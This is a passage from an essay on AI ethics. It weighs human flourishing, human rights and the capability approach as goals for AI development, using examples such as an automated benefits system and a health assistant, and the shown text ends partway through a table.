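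This is a reasonable way to keep a paper to a manageable size, but the boundary is in an odd place, because developers control a good deal that bears on justice. In the imaginary city described earlier, the developer decided which languages to test the assistant in and whether to train it on 100 residents' confidential files. It controlled both decisions as much as it controlled the chatbot's tone of voice. VanderWeele and Teubner also conclude that all thinking about AI should ultimately take flourishing as its frame. If so, they should explain where justice belongs in that frame, and limiting the scope of one paper doesn't do that.

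A limited scope cannot excuse a president for leaving out justice, because his job includes deciding how the law treats people who have never used a chatbot. The dispute over equity described earlier is a simpler explanation for the omission in Trump's order than any of these four explanations. In academic work on flourishing, the choice of scope and psychology's habits together explain most of the omission, and they probably reinforce each other.

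### What defenders of the phrase can reply

Defenders can say that a broad term lets people agree on what to do even when they disagree about why. VanderWeele and Teubner note that many domains recur across rival models of flourishing, so a researcher who prefers Ryff's model to theirs could still accept much of their advice. They also cite a survey in which more than 90% of Americans opposed sexually explicit conversations between chatbots and minors. A hedonist, an Aristotelian and a defender of children's rights could all support banning such conversations, and it would be foolish to delay a ban until they agreed on the nature of wellbeing.

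This is a good defence of a broad term when the term comes with a specific proposal. In the copyright dispute the reverse was true, because OpenAI and the film studios agreed on the values but disagreed about what to do. Trump's policy sentence is closer to the copyright dispute, since he attached no particular protection to the word "flourishing".

A second reply is that the critics' preferred words can be just as indefinite. Charlton McIlwain, a professor at New York University, made this complaint about Biden's 2023 order in New America's *Public Interest Technologists React to Executive Order on AI* (2023). He found its instructions on civil rights strikingly clear, but objected that Biden had left "equity" undefined and so confused it with reducing harm. In his view, equity also requires dismantling the systems that make algorithms prone to discriminate and giving the people who have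 suffered most from them the power to design alternatives. An agency that only tested its software for bias could claim to have advanced equity as the order uses the word, but it would fall far short of what McIlwain means by it.

The reply is effective against anyone who thinks that adding the word "equity" would be enough. It is a weaker defense of "flourishing", because McIlwain's praise for the civil rights instructions shows that a government can write clearly about at least part of justice when it wants to.

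Finally, an author can fail to mention justice without rejecting it. VanderWeele and Teubner clearly haven't rejected it, and critics who treat their paper and Trump's order as examples of the same attitude are being unfair to them. Still, omitting justice can have a similar practical effect to rejecting it. A developer who used the six domains as a checklist would be prompted to ask whether its chatbot encourages friendship, but not whose confidential files it had used for training.

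## The case for making flourishing the main goal

People who want flourishing to be the main goal of AI argue that the usual goals, such as productivity for companies and growth for governments, matter only because of what they allow people to do and become. Ober and Tasioulas (2024) give the fullest philosophical version of this argument in *AI Ethics with Aristotle*. They want anyone who develops or deploys an AI system to begin by saying what good it is meant to serve.

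### Preferences, wealth and rights

Ober and Tasioulas deny that economic growth and innovation are ultimate values. A country could increase both by developing weapons of mass destruction or selling addictive narcotics. They criticise the British government for proposing in 2023 to balance growth and innovation against risks to safety and fairness, as though all were valuable in the same way. Growth is valuable as a means to things like health and understanding, and its value also depends on how it is distributed.

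They reject satisfied preferences as the ultimate goal for the reasons Tasioulas gave earlier, chiefly that people's preferences can rest on false beliefs or on oppression. But they also explain that the idea appeals to engineers because it relies on data about what people want, counts everyone equally, and leaves little to personal judgment. They reply that values do not fit on one scale. A judge who sentences a criminal must weigh mercy against deterrence, and two sensible judges may weigh them differently without either being wrong. Some answers are still wrong, so this is not relativism, but a system built to find the single best option would often have none to find.

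Ober and Tasioulas support human rights and even propose a new one, a qualified right to have a human being make certain decisions. But they argue that rights are only part of ethics. We expect a schoolteacher or a carer for the elderly to be patient and kind, as well as to respect the rights of the people in her charge. A care home that replaced its staff with machines might violate nobody's rights and still take away much of what made the place bearable. Rights also don't cover some shared goods, such as an unspoilt landscape that no individual can claim.

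On this view, ethics is also a reason to build things. In a 2022 lecture at Oxford, Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, described how AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, could help scientists develop malaria vaccines and deal with plastic waste. Near the end he said he would turn to ethical issues, such as privacy. Ober and Tasioulas argue that he had been discussing ethics all along, because health and scientific understanding are among the great human goods.

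Ober and Tasioulas include justice in their account. They say a political community exists to provide the conditions in which every member can flourish as a free and equal citizen. The AI assistant in the imaginary city would fail this test because it left 100 residents worse off, even though it raised the average. Ober and Tasioulas also want citizens to take part directly in such decisions, so the residents would have had a say before anyone closed the advice office.

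### Positive alignment

In AI research, "alignment" means making AI systems act on human intentions and values. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes that this work should include actively supporting flourishing. Seven of the sixteen authors work at Google DeepMind, one at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, though all of them write in a personal capacity.

Laukkonen and colleagues begin with an analogy from psychology. For most of the twentieth century, psychologists concentrated on diagnosing and treating mental illness. They made great progress, but no one can learn what a good life is from a test for depression. Positive psychologists therefore began to study purpose, character and personal strengths. Laukkonen and colleagues think that alignment research has reached a similar point. They call most existing work "negative alignment", because researchers have concentrated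 on preventing misuse, loss of control and other harms.

Some studies have found that positive psychology can also reduce psychiatric symptoms, and Laukkonen and colleagues hope for a similar effect in AI. Developers now tend to correct faults such as sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them) one at a time, sometimes after the harm has occurred. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that a model trained towards people's real good might avoid many such faults without separate corrections. A developer could test this by training one model for flourishing and another only against known faults, then checking both for faults that neither model's training had covered.

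The analogy is weaker where people's interests conflict. A therapist who helps a patient find purpose rarely makes anyone else worse off, but an AI system that helps one person win a job or a lawsuit often does.

They explain what they think is missing with an analogy from dynamical systems. A ball rolls over a landscape, and its position represents how a model behaves. The valleys are "attractors", patterns the behaviour tends to settle into, and some of them are bad, such as manipulation or biased output. Safety training raises hills around the bad valleys, but the ball can still come to rest anywhere on a wide plain where behaviour is merely "not-unsafe". Positive alignment would add valleys on the far side, so that the ball tends to roll towards behaviour that benefits people.

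If a student asks a chatbot to write her history essay, and it produces an accurate and inoffensive one, the chatbot passes every safety test but she learns almost nothing. Laukkonen and colleagues argue that safety sets a minimum standard without giving AI anything higher to aim for. They add that developers cannot list every harm in advance once AI agents act for long periods in unfamiliar settings, whereas a model that understood what it was trying to achieve might cope with cases that no rule covers. They also think that talk of safety can hide value judgments. Nearly everyone accepts that a model should refuse to help build a bomb, but the same model may help a farmer run a factory farm more efficiently, which many people would object to.

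Existing methods already have something of a positive target, since companies train their models to be helpful, usually by having people compare answers and rewarding the kind they prefer. The better criticism, which Laukkonen and colleagues also make, is that this is often the wrong target, because users may prefer flattery to truth and a quick answer to real understanding. They acknowledge that companies have already moved in their direction. Anthropic's constitution describes the character it wants Claude to have, and in December 2025 OpenAI added the instruction to "love humanity" to its guidelines for models. The proposal would therefore extend existing work, which makes it more practical but less of a break with the past than Laukkonen and colleagues suggest.

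### Data, training and evaluation

The technical proposals begin with the text a model first learns from. Developers already filter out toxic material. Laukkonen and colleagues would also have them give extra weight to cooperative discussion and to ethical traditions from many cultures, and write synthetic examples where good ones are scarce. The filters would have to distinguish politeness from "genuine moral depth". Laukkonen and colleagues want to start this early because models acquire much of their moral and cultural competence at this stage, and what later training adds can be fragile.

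In later training, developers would reward qualities such as honesty and helpfulness separately, so that a high score on one could not hide a low score on the other. They would also train on conversations lasting months or years, so that a model could learn to resist passing wishes that conflict with the user's stated aims. For example, if a man had told his assistant that he was trying to stop gambling, it might remind him of this when he asked for the odds on a match. The reminder draws on his own goal, but refusing to give him the odds would raise the problem of paternalism.

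Making flourishing the main goal would change evaluation most. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, current tests of flourishing, including the Flourishing AI Benchmark, largely score a model's answers to single questions. They want researchers to follow users over time to find out whether an assistant helps them grow or makes them dependent on it. One proposed measure is "scaffolded success", in which the assistant helps someone complete a task and also builds their skills to do it alone or to supervise it expertly. Because long studies are slow, they would also track early signs, such as whether users feel more autonomous, more competent and closer to other people.

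Scaffolded success is the most promising of these ideas because a researcher could check it fairly easily. The student could write another essay a month later without the chatbot, and a teacher could compare it with her earlier work. But the measure suits education much better than most services. Someone who uses AI to file a tax return usually just wants it filed, and may flourish without understanding depreciation. A developer would have to know which skills a person cares about before counting dependence as a failure.

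### Advice on products and companions

VanderWeele and Teubner apply the same goal to decisions that developers and users can make now. They are more cautious about AI than Laukkonen and colleagues because they think many of its benefits are instrumental, while many of its threats are to things that are good in themselves. A chatbot that plans a holiday saves time, but one that does a person's thinking or replaces her friends removes part of what makes a life good, which saved time can't restore. They make the same point about creative work, where an AI poem may be better than an amateur's, but the person who ordered it has not written a poem. This resembles Nozick's reason for refusing the experience machine, which is that people want to do things, not only have the results.

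The contrast is too simple as a general account of AI. Robot-assisted surgery, one of VanderWeele and Teubner's own examples of a beneficial use, protects health, which they count as an end in itself. An AI companion that keeps someone at home affects friendship much as surgery affects health, by causing more or less of it. Comparing means on the benefit side with ends on the harm side understates the benefits. The argument works better for reasoning and creativity, where the activity itself is the good and nobody can do it for someone else.

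VanderWeele and Teubner advise developers to spend most of their effort on products whose effects are clearly good or neutral, such as tools for statistical analysis, even when more doubtful products would make more money. They accept that some products help up to a point. A chatbot might help an autistic child practise conversation, but it should then direct the child towards other people. They also want chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not human and to suggest other things to do. They advise users to ask with each use whether it is strengthening or weakening their abilities, and to check the sources of what a chatbot tells them.

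VanderWeele and Teubner's most controversial advice is to end AI companions. They cite research that found 72% of American teenagers have tried one and 52% use them regularly. They expect companions to relieve loneliness for a while but to leave users with less time for other people and unrealistic expectations of how much sympathy a friend or partner can offer. Companions may also harm people who don't use them. If many teenagers turn to chatbots, their peers will have fewer friends to choose from. This is a good reason not to leave the matter entirely to individual choice, though VanderWeele and Teubner acknowledge that the effect is hard to test.

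The evidence of long-term harm is thin. VanderWeele and Teubner cite a controlled study that lasted four weeks. Thayer (2026) also relies on this study in *Human Flourishing in the Age of AI* and quotes a summary of it, according to which some features, such as voice, modestly reduced loneliness, while heavy daily use was associated with greater loneliness and less socialising. But the link with heavy use may exist because lonely people use chatbots more. Another study Thayer cites, of more than 1,100 users of AI companions, found that people with fewer human relationships were more likely to seek them out. Some isolated people, such as a housebound widower with no visitors, may have no friendships for a chatbot to displace. VanderWeele and Teubner call for longer studies, and in their conclusion they ask developers only to "consider" discontinuing companions. The evidence fits that milder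 wording better than a general ban.

They want researchers to test AI products in randomised trials and suggest using VanderWeele's own twelve-question measure. VanderWeele discloses consulting fees from Gloo, a technology company that has a licence agreement with Harvard. Independent researchers should therefore run some of the trials, though these ties are no reason to dismiss the proposal.

### Solidarity or liberty

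People who share the goal of flourishing can disagree widely about justice. In May 2026, the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), a formal letter of papal teaching on protecting the human person in the age of AI, explicitly linked flourishing and justice. The pope signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter that began the modern series of encyclicals on social questions.

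Leo XIV judges AI by whether it serves "integral human development", which Case and VanderWeele, in *Grandeur of Humanity in the Age of AI*, equate with flourishing. They explain that he starts from the dignity of each person and the common good, then adds that material goods exist to sustain everyone's life, that people should manage them as locally as possible, and that solidarity makes each person responsible for all others. He defines social justice as the capacity of a social order to allow everyone, "particularly the weakest", to live a truly dignified life.

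Following these principles, Leo wants employers who introduce AI to take verifiable measures to protect workers' jobs, retraining and participation. He allows that governments may need to tax the windfall profits of AI companies, but says justice cannot wait until the wealth exists and politicians distribute it. Work matters for its own sake, as a path to maturity and fulfilment, so even a generous welfare payment would not fully compensate someone replaced by a machine. He also considers the low-paid workers who produce training data and mine the minerals for computer chips.

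VanderWeele mostly set justice aside in his paper with Teubner, but he welcomes all this. He and Case say the encyclical deals with the wider social concerns that the earlier paper only acknowledged.

Thayer wrote his paper for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former officials of Trump's first administration. He starts from the policy sentence of Trump's January 2025 order and supplies the definition of flourishing that the order lacks. In his definition, people flourish when they freely exercise their natural powers in pursuit of goods such as truth, love, beauty, community and justice. He finds this idea in the Declaration of Independence, where he reads "pursuit of Happiness" in Aristotle's sense, as developing character and serving others.

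Thayer argues that flourishing requires liberty to prevent tyranny and order to prevent anarchy. He thinks the state should protect the communities in which people pursue a good life, including the family, the church, the neighbourhood and the nation, without dictating what a good life is. He does not trust AI companies to protect these communities, because they make money by holding people's attention. He notes that OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, partly over doubts about his candour, and that Altman was soon back in charge. Thayer therefore wants laws requiring age checks and giving parents oversight of AI companions.

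Thayer also objects that data centres raise household electricity bills, and he supports the US government's case against RealPage, whose software allegedly let competing landlords pool private data and push up rents. He presents these complaints as a defence of families, but they are about fairness.

His account is less neutral about the good life than he says. To show that religious communities matter, he cites the Global Flourishing Study, in which people who attended services at least weekly scored 7.67 on average, against 6.86 for those who never did. The difference may partly reflect who attends, since people in poor health or without friends may be less likely to go. Even if attendance does improve lives, a government that promoted it through AI policy would be favouring some citizens' idea of a good life over others'.

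Thayer quotes Pope Leo with approval, and both put human relationships above efficiency and worry about AI companions and lost jobs. They differ over how far obligations extend. Leo's principle of solidarity plainly includes a woman in a poor country who labels violent images for an American AI company at very low pay. Thayer wants American communities to be the "center of gravity" of technology policy, and the woman belongs to none of the four communities he would protect, so her claim on the company would have to come from some other principle.

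Leo and Thayer both use more than the idea of flourishing to answer her case. Leo draws on Catholic social teaching, and Thayer on the American founding. The word "flourishing" doesn't specify an account of justice.

### From "safety is not enough" to a main goal

Laukkonen and colleagues give good reasons to think that avoiding harm is not enough, but these do not show that flourishing should be the main goal, because other aims also go beyond avoiding harm. For example, a developer could train an assistant to help people claim benefits they are entitled to, or to give them more control over their lives. A developer could also combine several aims, with flourishing as one of them.

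The difference matters when the user is not the only person affected. Suppose a landlord asks an assistant how to raise a tenant's rent as far as the law allows. The request is lawful, so a safety filter will probably allow it. An assistant designed for the landlord's flourishing might also ask whether he wants to be someone who drives out a family for an extra fifty pounds a month. An Aristotelian would approve, since justice is a virtue and part of a good life. But if the tenant has a claim to fair treatment, that claim doesn't depend on whether honouring it would make the landlord a better person.

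Laukkonen and colleagues, who defend flourishing as a goal, say that positive alignment complements safety rather than replaces it, and they include remaining "safe and cooperative" in its definition. This is sensible, but it makes flourishing one of at least two aims. They are also inconsistent about how to pursue it. They write of "maximizing human flourishing" in their abstract but say in their conclusion that nobody can reduce it to a single reward signal. The latter view is more plausible, but it leaves developers with nothing definite to maximise.

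VanderWeele and Teubner can answer that no other value competes with flourishing because it already includes everything that matters. Their definition covers every aspect of a person's life and the community around her. But the conflicts then become conflicts within flourishing, and the definition doesn't resolve them. The landlord and the tenant both want to flourish, and a developer who makes flourishing the goal must still decide what the assistant should do when one of them will lose.

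Ober and Tasioulas give the best answer, that flourishing explains why other values matter. People have a right not to be tortured because torture destroys things that any human life needs. They think a theory of rights that ignored this would list rules without giving reasons for them. Defenders of human rights can reply that people may agree on the rules while disagreeing about the good life. Still, the purpose of a rule need not decide each case. Doctors keep patients' secrets partly because patients who trust them get better care, but a doctor may not reveal a secret just because doing so would improve someone's health.

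Ober and Tasioulas would probably accept this. They treat rights as serious moral requirements and distinguish them from interests. They also warn governments against putting all AI regulation under a single heading, such as trust, safety or "the good". On their view, flourishing is at the foundation of ethics, but justice and rights also matter independently. This is the most defensible version of the view, but it doesn't justify a government or company in putting flourishing above everything else.

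Laukkonen and colleagues briefly discuss competing groups. They warn that serving the flourishing of wealthy, well-connected societies can take resources from other people or build in bias against them, and that those harmed are usually poor or already marginalised. They say that unless developers take care, a model will tend to serve the preferences that are easiest to read or have the most money behind them. They want alignment to include fairness between regions and economic classes. They also admit that when values flatly conflict, designing an AI system means choosing between them, and no optimisation can avoid this.

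Laukkonen and colleagues' technical programme does little to act on that warning. The most relevant work they cite is an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 people to help write principles for a model. The resulting model showed less bias across several social categories and performed equally well on standard tests. Less bias in a model's answers is encouraging, but it does not show who gains or loses once people use the model. One of the evaluations they list could make matters worse. It would add up the wellbeing of everyone affected and give more weight to those with closer connections to the AI agent. Large gains for people close to the system could then outweigh serious losses for people far from it, who are likely to include many of the poor and marginalised people Laukkonen and colleagues want to protect.

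## Rights as the floor under any idea of the good life

A goal for AI is an outcome that would be good to bring about. People who assert a right also say who has a claim, what that person is owed however much others would gain from denying it, who must honour the claim, and what must happen if someone denies it. People who put rights first think an AI system should meet such claims before anyone asks how much good it does, whether they take that good to be flourishing, pleasure or economic growth.

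### What a right adds to a goal

The philosopher Henry Shue held that a person with a right can demand that society guarantee some good against standard threats. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) adopts this account. A guarantee means the person must actually get the good, not just a promise of it. Limiting the guarantee to standard threats keeps the demand reasonable, so a government should prepare for droughts that could leave people hungry, but hardly for a meteorite.

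Imagine an agency that pays benefits to 10,000 people who are too ill to work. Its clerks take weeks to decide a claim, so it installs an automated system that takes a day and checks existing claims against employers' wage records. For 9,900 claimants, quicker payment raises flourishing by 0.3 on a ten-point scale. The system stops paying the other 100, though they are still entitled to the money, and their flourishing falls by 3 points. One of them, a former warehouse worker, appears to have a job because his old employer reported his final wages twice. He falls behind with his rent.

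Average flourishing rises by about 0.27, so an official who wanted only to raise the average would keep the system. She would keep it however badly the 100 fared, because the others gain 2,970 points in total and the 100 could lose at most 1,000, if each fell from ten to zero.

A more careful advocate of flourishing would give extra weight to the people who do worst. If she counted each point they lost ten times, the system would narrowly fail. But it would pass again if the agency had twice as many claimants and still wronged only 100 of them. The strength of the warehouse worker's complaint would then depend on how many other claimants were pleased with the service.

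It doesn't on a rights test, because the worker has a right to be paid, the agency has a duty to pay him, and paying other people faster does not reduce what it owes him. He can demand the overdue money and a corrected record, and perhaps compensation if he has lost his home.

No benefits system, including the old one, could guarantee that it would never stop a payment by mistake, so the threshold shouldn't require that. If the clerks used to wrong 150 people, for example, scrapping the new system would make matters worse. Faulty records are what Shue calls a standard threat, an ordinary danger in a benefits system, so the agency should warn claimants before it stops a payment, give its reasons, keep paying until an official has checked, and allow an independent appeal. A system without these protections fails even if it makes few errors. Officials can then compare the error rates of the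 systems that have them.

### Human rights as a basis for responsible AI

Modern human rights law grew out of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. Prabhakaran and colleagues treat human rights as a body of law, a set of moral claims, and a social movement. They think AI researchers would benefit from all three, because rights offer values that many cultures support, a way to divide responsibility, and a language that campaigners already use.

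Most prominent sets of AI principles mention human rights, but AI fairness researchers had largely ignored these rights. Prabhakaran and colleagues looked at 138 papers and abstracts from the 2019 and 2020 meetings of a leading AI fairness conference and found only one research paper that engaged with human rights scholarship. They argue that the field studies biased models closely but often fails to say whom the bias harms, or how.

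Prabhakaran and colleagues' main example is a platform that uses software to remove abusive posts. One widely used tool gave "I am a person" a toxicity score of 0.08 and "I am a deaf person" a score of 0.44. They first list everyone whose rights are at risk, whereas a fairness researcher might simply try to close the gap. Deaf people may lose some of their freedom of expression and suffer discrimination, and readers may miss what they have to say. If the platform loosens the filter, the people whom abusive posts attack may be less safe. Any moderators it hires to check the software's decisions have a right to decent working conditions, which hours of reading abuse may threaten. The platform's owners have a stake in the outcome, but none of their human rights are at risk.

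Rights can also be a reason to build AI. Under a 1966 treaty, everyone has a right to the "highest attainable standard" of health. What a poor country can attain depends on cost. If AI makes screening for diabetic eye disease cheap, as developers have tried to do in India, such a country's government may come to owe its citizens that screening.

### The Framework Convention on AI

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of European states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. States that join must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must apply the convention to public bodies and to companies acting on their behalf, so the benefits agency could not avoid it by hiring a contractor.

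The Council of Europe's convention also covers equity, since states undertake to adopt measures against inequality that aim at "fair, just and equitable outcomes". Its article on remedies fits the warehouse worker's case well. Where AI may significantly affect human rights, people must be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest a decision. But states owe these remedies only as far as their other international obligations require and their own legal systems allow, so in practice the worker would probably have to rely on national law.

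Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces how negotiators weakened the convention's protections. The first public draft, from June 2022, applied directly to companies and gave people affected by AI specific rights, including access to records and review by a human. Negotiators had removed both provisions by July 2023. States may now choose how to deal with companies that are not acting for a public body. Norway has said it will apply the convention's principles to them, Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", and the EU will rely mainly on its AI Act.

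The convention does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with people's rights. States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a "blanket exemption", which is a little too strong because such activities must still comply with international human rights law. But a traveller whom a security agency's software wrongly flags could not count on the convention's rules about information and complaints, which he would need to discover the mistake.

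The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only the EU, which is not a member of the Council, had ratified it. Blaszczyk is therefore right, for now, that the convention has little legal force, even though it is a treaty.

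### Human rights impact assessment

A human rights impact assessment identifies whose rights a system could harm and what to do about it. The convention requires states to have measures for assessing such risks but doesn't prescribe a single procedure. Its requirements, together with Prabhakaran and colleagues' example, suggest the following steps for the benefits agency.

1. Describe the system and its setting. The agency should record that the software can stop payments as well as approve them.
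2. List the rights-holders. They include claimants, children who depend on a claimant's income, and staff who will review the software's decisions.
3. Match rights to duties. Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, use the standard division into duties to respect, protect and fulfil. The agency must not withhold benefits wrongly, must prevent its supplier from misusing wage records, and must help eligible people to claim.
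4. Estimate how severe and how likely each harm is, and consult the people at risk. Clerks may regard a month without income as a delay, but a claimant can explain that it would cost him his home.
5. Test the system before using it. The agency could run it on old cases that officials later corrected, and compare its errors across groups.
6. Change the design or drop it. Under the convention, states must consider banning uses that they judge incompatible with human rights.
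7. Set up an appeal route, monitor the results, and repeat the assessment when the system or its use changes.

An agency could complete all these steps and still protect nobody. The convention requires consultation and testing only "where appropriate", and the officials who assess the system may be the same ones who want to buy it. States must set up independent oversight, but the overseers need not approve each assessment.

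The agency also shouldn't leave the work to a chatbot. Thais and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 on realistic cases about the right to water, and found overall accuracy of roughly 50 to 57%. On questions with fixed answers, the models were worst at recognising which duty someone had violated. This was a pilot on a single right, and stronger models have appeared since, but a human rights lawyer should still check the result.

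### Limits on optimisation

Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, proposes a two-stage rule to keep officials from simply adding up the risks and benefits listed in an assessment. Officials first exclude any option that materially infringes fundamental rights, breaks the law, clearly discriminates, or gives people no independent way to correct a mistake. Ahn calls this stage "non-compensatory", meaning that high scores elsewhere cannot make up for a failure. Officials then compare the remaining options on criteria such as accuracy, accessibility and cost.

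Suppose the agency can choose between two designs. One stops payments automatically, allows no independent appeal, and raises average flourishing by 0.27. The other keeps paying until an official has confirmed the decision and allows an appeal, but the extra work slows other claims, so the average rises by only 0.22. Anyone maximising the average would choose the automatic design, while Ahn would exclude it before comparing averages. Ahn adds that officials must not mark a requirement as satisfied when they lack the data to judge it, so an agency that had never measured its errors among disabled claimants could not assume that it did not discriminate against them.

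The forbidden-boundary principle applies a similar idea to AI agents. An agent must not do anything with serious outside consequences unless someone has authorised that kind of action in advance. Ahn compares this to the Book of Genesis, where God lets the first humans eat from every tree in the garden except one. A separate program would allow, hold or block each action, because an agent judging its own compliance could be mistaken or manipulated. The benefits agent could draft a letter telling the worker that payments will stop, but it could not stop the payments itself.

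Some evidence suggests that language models need such limits. For *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) put 1,124 questions about human rights to four models, mostly from late 2025. They judged 42% of Grok 4.1's answers contrary to the Universal Declaration, along with 36% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's, 11% of ChatGPT 5.1's and 10% of the Qatari model Fanar 2's. The models seldom rejected a right openly and more often argued from efficiency or risk. For example, three of the four supported heavier policing of neighbourhoods with high recorded crime without mentioning that extra patrols lead to extra arrests, which then seem to justify the patrols.

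The percentages are less reliable than the examples, because the researchers who wrote the questions also judged the answers, and some of their judgments are doubtful. They faulted two models for supporting the detention of someone who had made credible death threats, arguing that Article 9 of the Declaration prohibits detaining people for what they are expected to do. Article 9 prohibits only "arbitrary" detention, and threatening to kill someone is itself a crime in many countries.

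Ahn has not built or tested the system. The two-stage rule also depends heavily on which infringements count as "material". If officials include every small risk, no option will pass, and if they include very little, they will trade most rights against cost. Even so, they would have to write down their limits before they knew which option scored best, which makes it harder to adjust them to suit a favourite.

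### Objections to putting rights first

An agency could respect every claimant's rights and still run a cold, humiliating service. Ober and Tasioulas object to rights-only ethics on similar grounds, and the historian Samuel Moyn has criticised human rights doctrine for neglecting distributive justice. For example, everyone might receive enough to live on while a few investors took nearly all the wealth that AI created. Prabhakaran and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They call respect for human rights necessary but not sufficient, and borrow Shue's description of rights as a "morality of the depths".

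They could also say that some rights require a great deal. The Declaration includes a right to share in the benefits of science, which bears directly on who gains from AI. But the more a right requires, the less it resembles a floor. A government can refrain from torture whatever its budget, but it can't give everyone the best available medicine at once, so it has to set priorities.

Rights also conflict. One person's freedom of expression may invade another's privacy, and free movement can spread disease. A few rights, such as those against torture and slavery, allow no exceptions. Lawyers usually handle the others by asking whether a limit has a legitimate aim and goes no further than necessary. For instance, the agency may check claimants' wage records to prevent fraud but may not publish their names to shame them. Most rights therefore restrict the reasons for which a government may set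 someone's interests aside, and a slightly higher average is not a good enough reason.

This balancing requires judgment, and the language models researchers have tested do it unevenly. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models, most of them now old, 144 scenarios in which a government limits a right. The models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on civil and political ones. This may be reasonable, since international law gives governments more latitude over rights that are expensive to fulfil. The models also accepted more limits in Chinese and Hindi than in English, though machine translation may explain part of the difference. A claimant's rights should not depend on which language an official uses to question a model.

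A more practical difficulty is that human rights law mainly binds states. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), but those principles are not a treaty. Defenders can reply that states must protect people from companies, usually through national laws on matters such as privacy and discrimination. This answer works where such laws exist and courts enforce them. Elsewhere, a person wronged by a company's AI may have a moral claim but no legal remedy. A goal of flourishing would help that person even less, because hardly any company has a legal duty to make people flourish.

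Some critics regard human rights as Western values that powerful countries impose on others. Prabhakaran and colleagues reply that people from China, Chile, Lebanon and India helped to draft the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and that anti-colonial movements later used human rights against Western powers. They also cite support for these rights in African, Islamic and Confucian thought. This answers the charge that human rights belong only to the West, but it does not show that everyone agrees on each right. Saudi Arabia abstained when the United Nations adopted the Declaration, partly because it included the freedom to change one's religion. The case for a universal floor is therefore much stronger for protection from torture or hunger than for the whole Declaration.

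### Rights as conditions of flourishing

Prabhakaran and colleagues see rights and flourishing as goals that depend on each other. They hope that attention to rights will turn AI research towards "human welfare and a person's capacity to flourish".

People need rights in order to flourish partly because they need security. If the agency can stop anyone's income by mistake and without warning, even the 9,900 claimants whose payments never stop cannot safely sign a lease. Rights also depend on some idea of what matters in a life, as Ober and Tasioulas argue. For example, a subsistence income is a plausible human right because people can hardly live decently without it, but next-day payment is not, since they can manage without it.

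However, the purpose of a rule need not decide each case, as with the rule that doctors keep their patients' secrets. If the warehouse worker's rich brother quietly paid the rent, so that the worker's life went no worse, the agency would still owe the worker his money, and he could claim it without proving that he had suffered.

Once the agency has ruled out designs that violate rights, flourishing is a sensible basis for choosing among the rest. The agency might have a clerk telephone claimants before stopping a payment, which would be kinder than a form letter to someone who is ill and alone. A claimant who cannot read the letter may also be unable to appeal without the call. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who treats certain real freedoms as entitlements, would regard the call as a matter of justice as well as kindness.

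## Justice as what people are able to do and be

A claimant who cannot read the benefits agency's letter has the same right of appeal as anyone else, but she cannot use it until a clerk telephones her. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen has argued since the 1970s that justice depends on this difference between what people have and what they can do with it. Martha Nussbaum later built a partial theory of justice on his idea. Their capability approach is the most developed theory joining wellbeing to justice. They judge both by the kinds of life open to a person, which show how well off she is, and they hold that a just society owes everyone certain real freedoms.

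### Functionings, capabilities and conversion factors

A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished. A capability is a real freedom to achieve a functioning. A person who fasts and a person who starves may eat equally little, but only the one who fasts could have eaten more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) describes a woman who has the formal freedom to vote but not the capability, because she lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no transport.

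It also matters which freedoms a person can have together. A poor single parent may be able to take a job to feed her children, or stay at home to look after them, but not both. Counting the two options separately would make her seem better off than she is.

Sen developed the approach by criticising two other ways of judging how people are doing: by their resources, and by their pleasure or satisfaction. In a 1979 lecture, he compared two people with the same resources, one of whom has a disability. If she needs a wheelchair, she has less money left for everything else, and she still cannot enter a building that has no ramp. Measuring satisfaction could also miss her disadvantage, because she might be cheerful by nature. An official who wanted to equalise satisfaction could then give more money to a gloomy man with no disability.

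People may also be satisfied because they have stopped hoping for more. Sen and Nussbaum found many of these "adaptive preferences" among women whose societies treated them as second-class. A woman whose family never let her study may say that she doesn't want to. AI developers who rely on user ratings have the same problem, since a patient used to doctors who ignore her may give five stars to an assistant that barely responds to what she says.

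People could easily abuse this idea by dismissing any inconvenient wish as adaptive. Sen and Nussbaum reduce the danger by aiming at capabilities rather than functionings. They would make sure the woman could study, then let her decide whether to.

Conversion factors are the conditions that affect how much a person can do with a resource. A bicycle gives a woman mobility only if she can ride it (a personal factor), her society lets women cycle (a social factor) and there are decent roads (an environmental factor). Two people with identical bicycles can therefore have very different capabilities.

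### Ten hours with a health assistant

In a hypothetical example, a clinic gives two patients, Helen and Samira, 10 hours each with a voice-based health assistant. Helen can use 80% of that time well. Samira can use only 30%, because she speaks to the assistant in her second language, on a phone she shares with her family. Equal access therefore gives Helen 8 useful hours and Samira 3.

| Policy | Hours for Helen and Samira | Useful hours for each | Total useful hours |
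|---|---|---|---|
| Equal access | 10 and 10 | 8 and 3 | 11 |
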